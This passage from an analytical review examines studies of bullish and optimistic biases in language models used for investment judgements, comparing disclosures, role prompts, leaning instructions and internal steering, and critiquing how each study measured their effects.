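Park and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, repeating the balanced-evidence test on their five open models with a disclosure, a role prompt and a version without company names. In the main form of the disclosure, they told the model that earlier testing had found it to "systematically over-favor" one of the two answers, and asked it to acknowledge and correct for this tendency. In the role prompt, they asked it to act as a quantitative analyst who has no prior preference for buying or selling, treats all companies as anonymous and judges only the evidence in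 the prompt. Both texts included an instruction to weigh the evidence "even-handedly". The table gives the investment-bias score π for each model.

| Model | Baseline | Disclosure | Role | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.575 | +0.492 | +0.274 | +0.401 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.623 | −0.546 | −0.180 | +0.003 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +0.095 | +0.673 | +0.032 | +0.026 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.000 | +0.856 | +0.341 | +0.291 |
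| Mistral-24B | −0.029 | +1.000 | +0.497 | +0.650 |

Eight of the 15 results with an altered prompt are closer to zero than the model's baseline, and seven are further away. For the two instructions alone, five are closer and five are further away. Even these counts overstate the improvement. Llama-4-Scout's disclosure result counts as an improvement because its score moved from +0.623 to −0.546, which is slightly closer to zero, but the model went from buying 81% of the time to selling 77% of the time.

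Across the five models, the average distance from zero was 0.26 without an instruction, 0.71 with the disclosure, and 0.27 without company names. It was also 0.26 with the role prompt, because new tilts in Gemma-4-12B and Mistral-24B cancelled out the reductions in the other three models.

Llama-4-Scout had the highest score at baseline and the lowest with every altered prompt, while Mistral-24B showed the reverse pattern. An investment firm might choose Mistral-24B because it tested as neutral, add a paragraph about fairness as a precaution, and end up with the most bullish of the five models. Mistral-24B's disclosure score rounds to +1.000, which means it answered "sell" at most twice if the run had about 8,500 answers, like the baseline.

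Park and colleagues give confidence intervals for the baselines but not for the results with the altered prompts. The baseline intervals extend about 0.03 to 0.045 on either side. If the other scores are about as precise, most of the changes are far too large to be sampling error. The exceptions are DeepSeek-R1-14B's small improvements with the role prompt and without names, and perhaps Qwen3-8B's with the disclosure. The wording of the prompts is a larger source of uncertainty. Balanced cases are very sensitive to small changes in a prompt, and each model's score for each kind of instruction comes from a single wording, so a paraphrase might have given quite different scores.

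### Which disclosure each model received

The appendix prints two versions of the disclosure. One names the answer that the model over-favors, with a slot for "buy" or "sell". The other tells the model that testing found no strong tendency and that the model is "approximately calibrated". Park and colleagues do not report which model received which version, so the most surprising results are hard to explain.

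Qwen3-8B and Llama-4-Scout presumably received the "buy" version, since both lean strongly that way. Mistral-24B could have received any of the three versions. Its baseline was slightly below zero, so the prompt may have described it as favouring "sell", and the model then moved in the requested direction but much too far. If the prompt described it as calibrated, a text that suggested no direction turned an even split into near-unanimous buying. If the prompt described it as favouring "buy", the model moved in the opposite direction from the one requested. Only the first case would suggest that the model was responding to the meaning of the request.

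DeepSeek-R1-14B had a small but measurable bullish tilt before the disclosure and a large one after it. If the prompt named "buy" as the model's bias, the warning increased the tilt it was meant to reduce. If the prompt described the model as calibrated, the description was slightly wrong and did not warn the model against buying.

Wording shared by some of the prompts could also play a part. Both versions of the disclosure and the role prompt refer to "the buy and sell evidence", with "buy" first. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt without company names lacks the phrase and still made Gemma-4-12B and Mistral-24B more bullish.

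Alternatively, these two models may not have been neutral to begin with. Their scores of about zero could reflect a tendency to pick whichever option comes first. If extra text of any kind weakens that tendency, an existing preference for "buy" could appear.

### Why a correction can overshoot

An instruction to correct for a bias is hard to follow in this test. The model sees one company at a time, the evidence is evenly balanced, and it must answer "buy" or "sell", so no single answer is even-handed. If a model accepts that it favors "buy" too often and answers "sell" every time, each answer looks like a sensible correction, but together they give a score of −1.

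To score zero, the model would have to sell in about half of the tied cases and buy in the rest, without access to its other answers. The disclosure doesn't indicate which cases to change or how large the tilt is. A model that buys 55% of the time would get the same sentence as one that buys 81%, although the second needs a much larger correction. Llama-4-Scout's swing to −0.546 is roughly what one would expect if it often, but not always, broke ties toward "sell" after the warning.

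A test that allowed "hold" would let the model be even-handed within a single answer. It would also show whether the instruction makes the model answer "hold" when the evidence is balanced, or only changes which side it picks.

### Removing names and asking the model to ignore them

The version without company names mainly changes the input, but it also changes the instructions. Park and colleagues replaced the ticker symbol and the name with "[REDACTED]" and added an instruction to evaluate "based solely on the financial evidence". The evidence may still have identified some companies. For example, one of the items about Boeing evidently mentioned the 737 MAX.

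Llama-4-Scout's score fell from +0.623 to +0.003 with this prompt. Its tilt may have come from a bias toward well-known companies, but the added sentence could also have contributed to the drop. Company bias does not as easily explain why Mistral-24B's score rose from −0.029 to +0.650, unless that model was biased against the same companies.

The scores without names are similar to those with the role prompt, which asks the model to treat companies as anonymous. The two scores differ by less than 0.2 in every model, although they range from −0.18 to +0.65 across models. Asking a model to ignore names may therefore have much the same effect as removing them. But both prompts also tell the model to rely only on the evidence, and that instruction could explain the similarity. Removing the names without adding that instruction, and adding the instruction with the names left in, would separate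 these explanations.

### How much evidence the instructions are worth

The fitted response curve, π = tanh(k(x − δ)), makes it possible to express these changes in units of evidence. At balanced evidence x is zero, so the switching point is

δ = −artanh(π) / k

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For Qwen3-8B, k is 1.806. If the instruction doesn't change k, the scores imply the following switching points. The last column converts them into the mix of evidence at which the model would buy and sell equally often.

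| Prompt | π | Implied switching point | Share of bearish items at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +0.575 | about −0.35 | 67% |
| Disclosure | +0.492 | −0.30 | 65% |
| Names removed | +0.401 | −0.24 | 62% |
| Role | +0.274 | −0.16 | 58% |

The disclosure moved Qwen3-8B's switching point, where it is as likely to sell as to buy, by only about 0.05, and the role prompt moved it by about 0.2. By comparison, replacing one of four bearish items with a bullish one moves the evidence by 0.5. With either instruction, the model still needed more bad news than good to reach its switching point.

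The assumption about k matters a lot here because a model that responds less to evidence also scores closer to zero on balanced cases. If k fell from 1.81 to 0.81 with no change in the switching point, Qwen3-8B would score +0.274, the same as with the role prompt. The instruction could therefore have reduced the tilt or made the model less than half as responsive to the news.

A change in k alone can explain some of the improvements, but not the cases where the tilt got worse. Changing k can alter the size of a score but not its sign, so Llama-4-Scout's reversal requires a shift in its switching point. Gemma-4-12B and Mistral-24B had fitted switching points very slightly above zero, so a steeper curve would have pushed their scores below zero, but their scores went well above it. The fitted curves give stronger evidence that instructions can create or reverse a tilt than that they reduced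 one in Qwen3-8B.

If k stayed the same, the disclosure shifted Gemma-4-12B's switching point by about 0.45, almost as much as replacing a bearish item with a bullish one. For Mistral-24B, whose score rounds to +1.000, the same calculation puts the switching point below −2, which implies that the model would buy even on completely bearish evidence, with four pieces of bad news and no good news. That may be true, but it is at least as likely that the old curve no longer describes the model. Park and colleagues report the test with unequal evidence only without these prompts, so their results don't show whether Mistral-24B could still identify a bad investment when given the disclosure.

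### A warning about optimism

Cho and Koshiyama tested a general warning on one model, GPT-5.4. They added a paragraph to the start of the system prompt, telling the model that research shows AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones. They asked it to correct for this and to try to be objective instead of defaulting to optimistic or pessimistic estimates. The average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0 (3.6 points before rounding).

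They conclude that the warning removed about a third of GPT-5.4's Skew of +10.0. But a change in the average estimate can't be subtracted from Skew, because Skew is based on the sum of the success and failure answers. How much it changes depends on which of the two answers moved, and in which direction. Suppose a model starts at 55 for both, and its success answer then falls by 3.6 points.

| | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew | Half the difference |
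|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 55 | 55 | +10 | 0 |
| Only success falls | 51.4 | 55 | +6.4 | −1.8 |
| Success falls, failure rises | 51.4 | 58.6 | +10 | −3.6 |
| Both fall | 51.4 | 51.4 | +2.8 | 0 |

The claim about a third is correct only if the model's estimate of the chance of failure doesn't change. If the model follows the warning, it lowers its estimates of good outcomes and raises its estimates of bad ones, so its Skew stays at +10 and the benchmark shows no improvement. Skew drops most when both estimates fall, although the model still favours success at least as much as before.

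The starting figure of 49.5 doesn't fit the other results either. GPT-5.4's success and failure answers each averaged more than 54 in the run where they were reported separately, so the warning test probably used a different set of questions or answers. If 49.5 and 46.0 were averages over complete pairs, Skew would have been −1 before the warning and −8 after it.

A warning about optimism slightly lowered one model's probabilities. To find out whether it reduced optimism, Cho and Koshiyama would need to report the answers about success and failure separately, with and without the warning. Testing a matching warning about pessimism would also help. If that lowered the probabilities too, the model would be reacting to something other than the direction named in the warning.

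### A role compared with a definition

A specific instruction can work better than a general one, at least for reducing extrapolation bias. Gao and colleagues tested two additions to a forecasting prompt for Qwen3-32B. One was the sentence "You are a sophisticated rational investor." The other was a paragraph that defined extrapolation bias as giving too much weight to recent data and told the model to avoid it. They compared each version with the original prompt.

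They reran their test of how strongly the forecasts follow past stock returns. They also made artificial series in which each number was a fixed share of the previous one plus random noise. A share of 0 makes the past useless for forecasting, while a share of 1 makes the latest number the best forecast of the next. They gave the model 40 numbers at a time and had it forecast the next two, so it revised its forecast of a given number after receiving one more value. The overreaction figures below show how far, on average, the outcome fell short of the revised forecast for each point the model had raised it.

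| | No instruction | Rational investor | Definition of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the latest month's return | 0.394 | 0.430 | 0.234 |
| Weight on the month before | 0.111 | 0.138 | 0.070 |
| Overreaction, share of 0 | 0.456 | 0.472 | 0.438 |
| Overreaction, share of 0.8 | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.155 |
| Overreaction, share of 1 | 0.260 | 0.255 | 0.150 |

The role made extrapolation from stock returns slightly worse and left overreaction in the artificial series about the same. The definition cut the weight on the latest month's return by about 40%. The correct weight was slightly negative, because actual returns were about 0.05 points lower for each extra point gained in the latest month. The definition therefore closed a little over a third of the gap between the original weight and the correct one.

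The definition also helped least where it was most needed. When the past was useless for prediction, the model should have ignored the latest number, but the definition hardly changed its overreaction. When the share was 0.8, the definition halved overreaction. The prompt describes the bias as assuming that "recent trends will continue", and perhaps the model didn't treat pure noise as a trend.

These results concern extrapolation, which a model can do without being bullish or bearish overall. Without an added instruction, Qwen3-32B's average forecast was 1.1% a month, the same as the average actual return, so it had no average bullish bias for the prompts to remove. The stock regression also gives each company and each month its own average level, so the weights in the table would stay the same if a prompt raised every forecast by one point.

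Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in a broader study, *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They gave several families of models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed for people, and found that telling the models to make rational decisions reduced biases. According to Gao and colleagues, the reductions were modest, appeared only in some settings, and required trying several prompts.

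The two studies may not conflict. A request to decide rationally may have more effect than a sentence that gives the model a job title, and some tasks have a clearer rational answer than predicting next month's return. Bini and colleagues found that large, advanced models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs but more human-like ones in tasks about preferences. So a prompt that reduces one kind of bias may have nothing to correct in another. Chen and colleagues' warning to GPT-4o about human biases and the Reddit study's professional-investor sentence were both broadly worded, and both had little effect.

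### Showing the model both sides

Rewriting a question may help more than warning the model about how it might misread the question. *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), published by CFA Institute, a professional body for people who work in investment, tested this on framing bias. This is the tendency to judge the same facts differently when they are presented as good or bad news, such as a fund manager reporting that 90% of clients stayed or that 10% left. The researchers sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models, covering ten situations such as credit defaults, risky concentrations of assets and falls in a portfolio's value from its peak.

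Framing affected answers most strongly and consistently on questions about falls from a peak and about keeping clients. Telling the models to avoid bias did not significantly reduce the effect, and defining framing bias in the prompt did little. Having a person rewrite the prompt to include both the positive and the negative presentation reduced the effect most. Using a separate language model to detect and rewrite one-sided prompts also worked in most cases, though no better than having a person do it.

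This is useful advice for prompt writers, but the comparison slightly favours the rewritten versions. Once the positive and negative prompts each contain both presentations, they are nearly the same text, so their answers should be similar even if the model is as easily swayed as before. With an instruction, the two prompts still differ, so it is harder to get the same answer to both.

A balanced prompt also doesn't remove a directional tilt, as the lopsided scores on balanced evidence show. Suppose a model recommends a fund 80% of the time after a positive presentation and 40% of the time after a negative one. If rewriting each prompt to include both presentations brings both rates to 75%, the framing gap is gone. Whether 75% is too high depends on the fund's merits, which the framing test doesn't measure.

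### What a comparison needs

An instruction's effect is the difference between a model's answers with and without it, when everything else is the same. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) provide an unusually clean example in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, although they studied what happens when a model is told the purpose of its task, not when it is asked to be fair. They asked GPT-4o-mini to score the sentiment of company earnings calls from −1 to +1, using two prompts that were identical except that one added a sentence saying the score would later help predict the company's stock return for the month.

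They then measured the return from buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores and selling the fifth with the lowest. In the months before the model's knowledge ended in October 2023, the return was 1.07% a month without the extra sentence and 1.55% with it. In later months the returns were almost equal, at 2.24% and 2.27%. The sentence improved the scores only when the model could have learned what happened next, which suggests it encouraged the model to use hindsight.

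In one case, Cao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to score First Republic Bank for April 2023, shortly before the bank failed on 1 May. The score was +0.3 when the prompt did not state the purpose and −0.55 when it did, although the added sentence had no bullish or bearish content. With the purpose stated, the model's written reasoning also mentioned the coming failure. An earlier exchange about whether sentiment predicts returns had about the same overall effect as stating the purpose, which is another reason to begin each test question in a new conversation.

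Cao and colleagues also tried to undo the effect with a longer instruction that told the model to choose an initial score, look for signs that the score relied on hindsight, and then reduce that reliance. In their main regression, the extra predictive power before the cutoff fell by about 45%, from 0.682 (standard error 0.299) to 0.373 (standard error 0.214). If the two estimates were independent, the drop of 0.309 would have a standard error of about 0.37, so it could be chance. The estimates share much of their data, so the actual standard error is probably smaller, but Cao and colleagues don't report a direct test of the difference.

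The study can't show whether disclosing the purpose makes a model more bullish on average, because its regressions and portfolios depend only on how the companies rank within each month.

### A study without an uninstructed condition

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) show the problem with omitting a comparison. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer in three ways, once with grammar mistakes, once in informal language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5-72B graded all 240 answers from 1 to 10. The prompt told the models not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English.

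The penalties were small in mathematics and programming but large for essays. Llama deducted an average of 1.90 points from informal essays and 1.35 from essays with non-native phrasing, while Qwen deducted 1.20 and 0.90. Jadhav and colleagues describe this as a failure of prompt-based debiasing and suggest that the bias lies deeper than instructions can reach.

Their design doesn't support that conclusion, because all 480 gradings used the same instructions. If Llama would have deducted 3.8 points from informal essays without the instructions, they halved the penalty. If it would have deducted 1.9 points, they had no effect, and if it would have deducted 1 point, they increased the penalty. The reported penalty of 1.90 points is compatible with all three possibilities.

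The study shows that a penalty remained after the instructions, which matters for a school that plans to use a similar prompt. But some of the penalty for essays may be fair. It is hard to make an argument informal without making it less clear or precise, and Jadhav and colleagues assigned one human score to each question instead of having people grade the rewritten answers separately.

They could measure the effect of the instructions by deleting them and having both models grade the same 240 answers again. The effect is the penalty without the instructions minus the penalty with them. Comparing only the grades of the informal essays would not be enough, because an instruction to be lenient about style might raise every grade by a point and leave the gap between formal and informal essays unchanged.

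The standard OptimismBench prompt already includes an instruction to ignore whether an outcome is good or bad, so the test on GPT-5.4 compared a prompt with one request for neutrality to a prompt with two. The 3.6-point fall measures the effect of adding the second request. To measure the effect of both, Cho and Koshiyama would need a third prompt with neither request.

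## What happens when a model is told to be less optimistic or more bearish

Unlike an even-handedness instruction, a leaning instruction names a direction, such as "be less optimistic", and sometimes an amount, such as "30% more negative". A user might give one to cancel a bias found in testing, or simply because they want a cautious view, as a pension fund might. In both cases, the user needs to know how much the instruction will change the model's answers.

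### Labelling two million news alerts

The revised version of *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* tests such instructions on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model from 2024, using about 2.1 million Reuters alerts on American companies from 2015 to 2024. Reuters published the alerts while the market was closed, and they averaged 86 characters, about the length of a headline. The prompt told the model to answer as a financial news analyst with one letter, "P (positive return) or N (negative return)", so it couldn't call the news neutral.

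To make the model more bearish, the researchers added an instruction to be "less optimistic" or "x% more negative". The paper quotes only these phrases, not the full instruction, and doesn't give the wording used to make the model more bullish.

For comparison, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and strengthened or weakened one of the model's internal features while it processed each alert. The feature is a pattern of activity associated with expressions of positive sentiment and appreciation. The table shows the share of alerts that the model labelled positive.

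| Setting | With an instruction | With internal steering |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.0% | 58.4% |
| −50 | 0.2% | 61.6% |
| −30 | 0.1% | 64.2% |
| 0 | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| +30 | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| +50 | 83.2% | 72.0% |
| +100 | 92.6% | 77.4% |

A setting of 30 is presumably the percentage in the instruction in the first column, but the strength of the internal change in the second, so the columns can be compared only by how the share of positive labels changes as the setting increases. Steering moved the share by a few points at each step. The mildest negative instruction cut it from two-thirds to almost nothing, so stronger ones could hardly lower it further. Among the positive instructions, asking for 50 produced slightly fewer positive labels than asking for 30.

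Instructions of equal size in opposite directions also had very unequal effects. If the alerts' evidence scores follow a bell curve, the −30 instruction moved the model's threshold about six times as far as the +30 instruction.

At −30, the model still labelled about 2,000 alerts positive, and these had an average daily return of 3.4%, compared with 0.95% for the positive alerts under the original prompt. The model was still using the news, but it labelled only exceptionally good news positive. At −100 the average fell to 0.66%, but so few positive alerts remained that this could be chance.

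### Was 67.6% too high?

The researchers describe the original 67.6% as an optimism bias, which is correct only if less than 67.6% of the alerts were good news. Their appendix reports that 48.7% of the alerts came with a positive return during the trading day. By that standard, the model's share of positive labels was about 19 percentage points too high, and the strongest downward steering removed about half of the excess.

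But the percentage of stocks that rose can differ from the percentage of news that was good. A company's stock can fall after it reports higher profits because investors had expected even more. The question in the prompt was about returns, so prices are a fair measure, but it didn't specify a period.

The average return across all the alerts was positive, at about +0.33% a day, even though fewer than half of the stocks rose during the session. This can happen when gains are larger than losses. A model that took "positive return" to mean a positive expected return would therefore have some reason to favour P.

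The published averages also give a rough idea of which alerts changed label. If steering at −100 only turned positive labels into negative ones, the alerts it changed had an average return of about +0.3%, almost the same as the whole sample's average. They were ordinary news, not bad news that the model had mistaken for good. Labeling them negative makes sense for finding stocks that will do worse than others, but not for finding stocks that will lose money on average.

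### Trading on the labels

The researchers then simulated a strategy that bought the stocks with positive labels each morning and bet against those with negative labels. Its annualized Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much the returns fluctuate, was 4.24 with the original labels and 4.51 with downward steering. The ratio was 0.28 and 1.67 at the two most extreme instruction settings. Steering also raised the ratio in the February 2026 version of the study, from 3.87 to 4.28.

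The Sharpe ratio can rise without the labels becoming more accurate. The gap between the average returns of positive and negative alerts shrank from 1.89 percentage points without steering to 1.72 at −100. Some of the improvement in the ratio may have come from a more even split, because steering also raised the share of negative alerts from 32% to 42%, which spreads the bets against stocks over more companies. If each stock's fluctuations were independent, the new split alone would make the strategy's returns about 5% less noisy, which is close to the full 6% improvement in the Sharpe ratio.

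The same reasoning helps explain why the instructions did so badly. At −100, the model labelled fewer than 1,100 alerts positive in ten years, less than one every two trading days, so the strategy often had nothing to buy. The researchers conclude that the instructions removed much of the valuable information in the labels. That conclusion fits the negative instructions better than the positive ones. At +100, the labels still separated good news from bad, since the few alerts that the model still labelled negative had an average return of −2.21%, against +0.54% for the positive ones.

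### Stricter instructions in newer models

Gemma-2-9B-IT is small and two years old, and a better model might follow "30% more negative" more sensibly. The same researchers tested this with a different instruction. They told models to be 10%, 20%, 30% and so on more risk-averse when choosing between an S&P 500 index fund and US government bonds. In both Gemma and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5, the probability of choosing each option jumped abruptly instead of changing gradually. The jumps remained when they tested only changes between −10% and +10%.

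A jump on one question is weaker evidence than the news result, because even a small shift from the instruction will switch a decisive model's answer if it crosses the model's threshold. Across two million different alerts, a small shift should change only the close cases.

The risk-aversion instruction also affected questions where risk was irrelevant. In one, Gemma had to choose between two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million in today's money and the other $7 million. The instruction could make it choose the $7 million project, but with internal steering it still chose the $12 million project at every strength tested.

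In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter prompt on 12 models, most of them much newer than Gemma-2. They extracted 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked the models whether each plan was methodologically sound. Based on reviewers' scores, 641 proposals were labelled sound and 458 weak. The strict prompt included the instruction "Default to 'low' unless the evidence clearly demonstrates strong scientific rigor". It also listed faults to penalise, so it gave more guidance than a bare instruction to be more critical.

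The table shows the percentage of proposals approved with the standard prompt and then with the strict one. The last column combines the published rates for weak and sound proposals.

| Model | Weak proposals | Sound proposals | All proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 → 0.0 | 74.6 → 0.0 | 58 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8 → 27.8 | 97.2 → 66.4 | 87 → 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3 → 23.6 | 98.1 → 60.4 | 91 → 45 |
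| Llama 3.3-70B | 98.0 → 60.7 | 99.4 → 76.1 | 99 → 70 |
| Average of 12 models | 74.0 → 19.9 | 91.8 → 36.2 | 84 → 29 |

The reviewers rated 58% of the proposals sound. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 also approved 58%, so it had no overall lean by this measure, though it often approved the wrong ones. The strict prompt made it reject every proposal. With the same strict prompt, Llama 3.3-70B still approved too many, and Claude Opus 4.6's approval rate moved fairly close to the reviewers' 58%.

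Opus's overall score, which gives weak and sound proposals equal weight, rose from 60.2 to 69.1, but the model didn't get better at telling the two apart. Its sensitivity, the standard signal-detection measure of that ability, works out at 1.33 before the prompt and 1.01 after. The score rose because Opus had been approving far too many proposals and the prompt happened to raise its threshold for approval by a useful amount.

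The reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, so their scores are an imperfect standard. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. Measured against these judgements, the strict prompt cut approvals of weak proposals from 64.8% to 15.0% and approvals of sound ones from 91.1% to 32.5%. The average overall score rose from 48.9 to 56.5, whereas it had fallen from 54.9 to 51.1 on the full set with the reviewers' labels. Whether the instruction helps on average depends on who judges the proposals and which proposals are tested, but in both tests it greatly reduced approvals of sound proposals.

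### Long documents

The news alerts were very short. Park and colleagues tested whether a bearish instruction is as effective in longer texts. For each of 100 companies, they gave Qwen3-8B a 20-point summary of the latest earnings call, in which executives discuss results with investors, and asked for an investment thesis. They lengthened the prompt by putting transcripts of unrelated companies' calls before the summary. The prompt grew from about 550 tokens (words or word fragments) to 16,025, while the summary stayed the same and always came just before the request.

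Park and colleagues compared telling a model to be bearish in the system prompt with adjusting a single neuron inside it and giving no such instruction. They had set the size of the adjustment on 120 other companies so that both methods made the model equally bearish at the shortest prompt length. As the prompt grew, the instruction's effect steadily weakened, while the adjustment's effect stayed about the same and varied less from company to company. They chart the decline without giving figures, and they don't print the instruction.

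One explanation is that the instruction becomes a smaller part of what the model reads. A 50-token instruction makes up 9% of a 550-token prompt but 0.3% of a 16,025-token one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises research in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the system prompt received less weight as the text grew. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found a similar decline in models assigned a character. The longest conversations in that study used little more than half of the text the models could handle, so the models could still read the instructions.

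The 15,000 tokens of added earnings-call transcripts may also have pushed the model toward a bullish answer, since executives usually present their results favourably. The internal adjustment still worked with the same transcripts, but it acts on every token, including those in the transcripts. Two further conditions would help separate the explanations. One would use neutral filler, such as weather reports, and the other would repeat the instruction just before the final request.

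### Asking for "10% less optimism"

A percentage in a leaning instruction has no agreed meaning, even though it looks precise. Gemma originally labelled 32.4% of the alerts negative. "30% more negative" could mean 30% more negative labels, which would leave 57.9% of the alerts positive; 30 percentage points more, which would leave 37.6%; or 30% fewer positive labels, which would leave 47.3%. All three readings are reasonable, but Gemma labelled only 0.1% of the alerts positive, far below any of them.

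Even if "30% more negative" had an agreed meaning, the model couldn't easily have followed the instruction. It judged each case without seeing its other answers, as it did when the disclosures of bias overshot, and a single-letter answer can't be 30% more negative.

Models don't reliably follow words such as "slightly" either. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, 2025) asked models to rewrite texts to be, for example, slightly more formal or much harder to read. They measured each change on a scale from 0 to 1, using "slightly" for requested changes below 0.2 and "much" for those above 0.5, and compared the model's change with the request. The median error along the requested direction was 67% of the requested change for Llama 3.1-8B and 46% for the 70B version. The models also changed features of the text that they hadn't been asked to change.

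Anyone who wants 10% less optimism therefore has to decide what the 10% refers to and measure whether the wording produces it. This requires test cases with known outcomes that are similar in length to the real ones, and the test has to be repeated whenever the model or the wording changes. Internal steering needs the same calibration. According to the news study, steering strength has no common scale across tasks either, although a gradual response makes a suitable setting easier to find.

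Correcting the model's output is often simpler than changing the prompt. If the model's probability for each label is available, a program can accept "positive" only above 70% instead of 50%, or above whatever cut-off gives the right share of positive labels on the test cases. This keeps the model's ranking of the news and lets the user choose the size of the correction directly.

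## Where the tilt comes from and whether it can be changed inside the model

Correcting a model's output leaves the tilt in place. Removing it at the source would be more thorough, but first someone has to find the source. One common argument infers it from the failure of instructions:

1. The tilt survives a warning.
2. A superficial tilt would not survive a warning.
3. Therefore the tilt lies deep in the model.

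Cho and Koshiyama write that a bias that persists after their warning reflects "a deeper property of the model's learned representations". Gao and colleagues similarly argue that extrapolation must lie in the model's weights, because telling the model to be a rational investor didn't reduce it.

### From persistence to depth

The first premise holds for some models and some wordings. According to a talk summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), pointing models to the research on optimism did little to reduce their own optimism. But Llama-4-Scout went from mostly buying to mostly selling after a disclosure, and prompting with Gao and colleagues' own definition of extrapolation cut the weight on the latest return by about 40%. The published averages don't show whether GPT-5.4's tilt persisted after the warning.

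The second premise is weaker, because whether a prompt changes a behavior doesn't reliably show how deeply the model learned it. Even a trivial fault can resist a prompt. Suppose a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too high, and its owner knows only that scales often read high. The owner can't correct the reading, even though turning one screw would fix the scale. A model warned about its bias is in a similar position, since it learns the direction of its error but not the size. Prompts can also change thoroughly learned habits. A model may learn English from a huge amount of pretraining text, yet a one-line instruction can make it answer in French.

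The conclusion that the tilt is "deep" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model learned the tilt early, that many of its weights contribute to it, or that it is hard to change with prompts. A failed warning is direct evidence only for the third meaning, which repeats the original observation. Saying that the weights encode the tilt doesn't settle which meaning is right, because everything a model does depends on its weights, including how it responds to a warning.

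In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and a Llama model, extra training toward harmless, helpful and honest answers, then measured how much risk they took. One test offered the model $10 and let it bet any part of the money, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. The bet gains about 15 cents per dollar on average, so a model that declines it gives up expected profit for safety. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk-taking by 2% to 8%.

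The models learned this caution last, yet it persisted when the prompt told them to take more risk. Risk aversion is a preference and not necessarily a tilt, since an investor can reasonably refuse a favourable bet. But Ouyang and colleagues also had models forecast companies' investment spending from earnings calls. The most heavily trained models forecast too little, an error that came from late training and is closer to a bearish tilt.

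### Before and after post-training

Comparing base models with the chat models built from them makes it easier to study whether a model learned its tilt early. Cho and Koshiyama ran OptimismBench on eleven such pairs.

| Model | Skew, base | Skew, chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
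| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered skew in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training also sets the sign of the bias. That fits the Llama chat models, which all score above zero, but the Qwen chat models in these pairs range from −21.4 to +9.0. Two larger Qwen chat models, tested without a base version, scored +9.6 and +11.2.

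Cho and Koshiyama estimate the probability of such uniform results arising by chance at 1 in 32 for Qwen and 1 in 16 for Llama. These estimates treat the pairs as independent, but models in a family share much of their training. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's post-training rewarded helpfulness while Qwen's gave more weight to truthfulness, and they say this still needs testing.

Skew is the sum of the two stated chances minus 100, so these results don't show whether post-training made a model more or less optimistic. Qwen3-8B's two answers added up to about 116 before post-training and 102 after it. Suppose the chat model gives 51% to both success and failure. Post-training removed an optimistic lean if the base model gave 65% to success and 51% to failure, and a pessimistic lean if those two numbers were swapped. Skew falls by 14 points either way. The table does show that consistency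 improved in five pairs and worsened in six.

The same data could answer the question about optimism through half the difference between the success answer, s, and the failure answer, f. The base and chat models judged the same scenarios, so subtracting one result from the other removes the unknown true chance of success:

change in tilt = (s − f)/2 for the chat model − (s − f)/2 for the base model

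Cho and Koshiyama have released the individual responses, so other researchers can calculate this without running the models again.

But some of the base models may not have been answering the question. Only 58% to 63% of answers from the two Llama-3.1 base models were readable, and only about 11% of Mistral's, compared with at least 91% for the other base models. Cho and Koshiyama attribute the unreadable Llama answers to formatting and found no link between them and whether the question was about success or failure. Even readable answers can be meaningless. A base model that ignored every scenario and wrote "33" each time would score −34, almost exactly what Llama-3.2-1B scored. Post-training that taught such a model to use the scenario could raise its Skew by tens of points without making it more optimistic.

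Qwen3-8B bought 79% of the time on balanced evidence, but its chat score of +2.1 is among the closest to zero. Finding the source of its Skew would therefore explain little about its bullishness. The Reddit study compared bullishness directly in a base model and an assistant, but it covered only one pair, and its estimate of how much of the bullishness came from post-training depended on which model scored the replies.

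To separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They used three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as framing and anchoring. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The result also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

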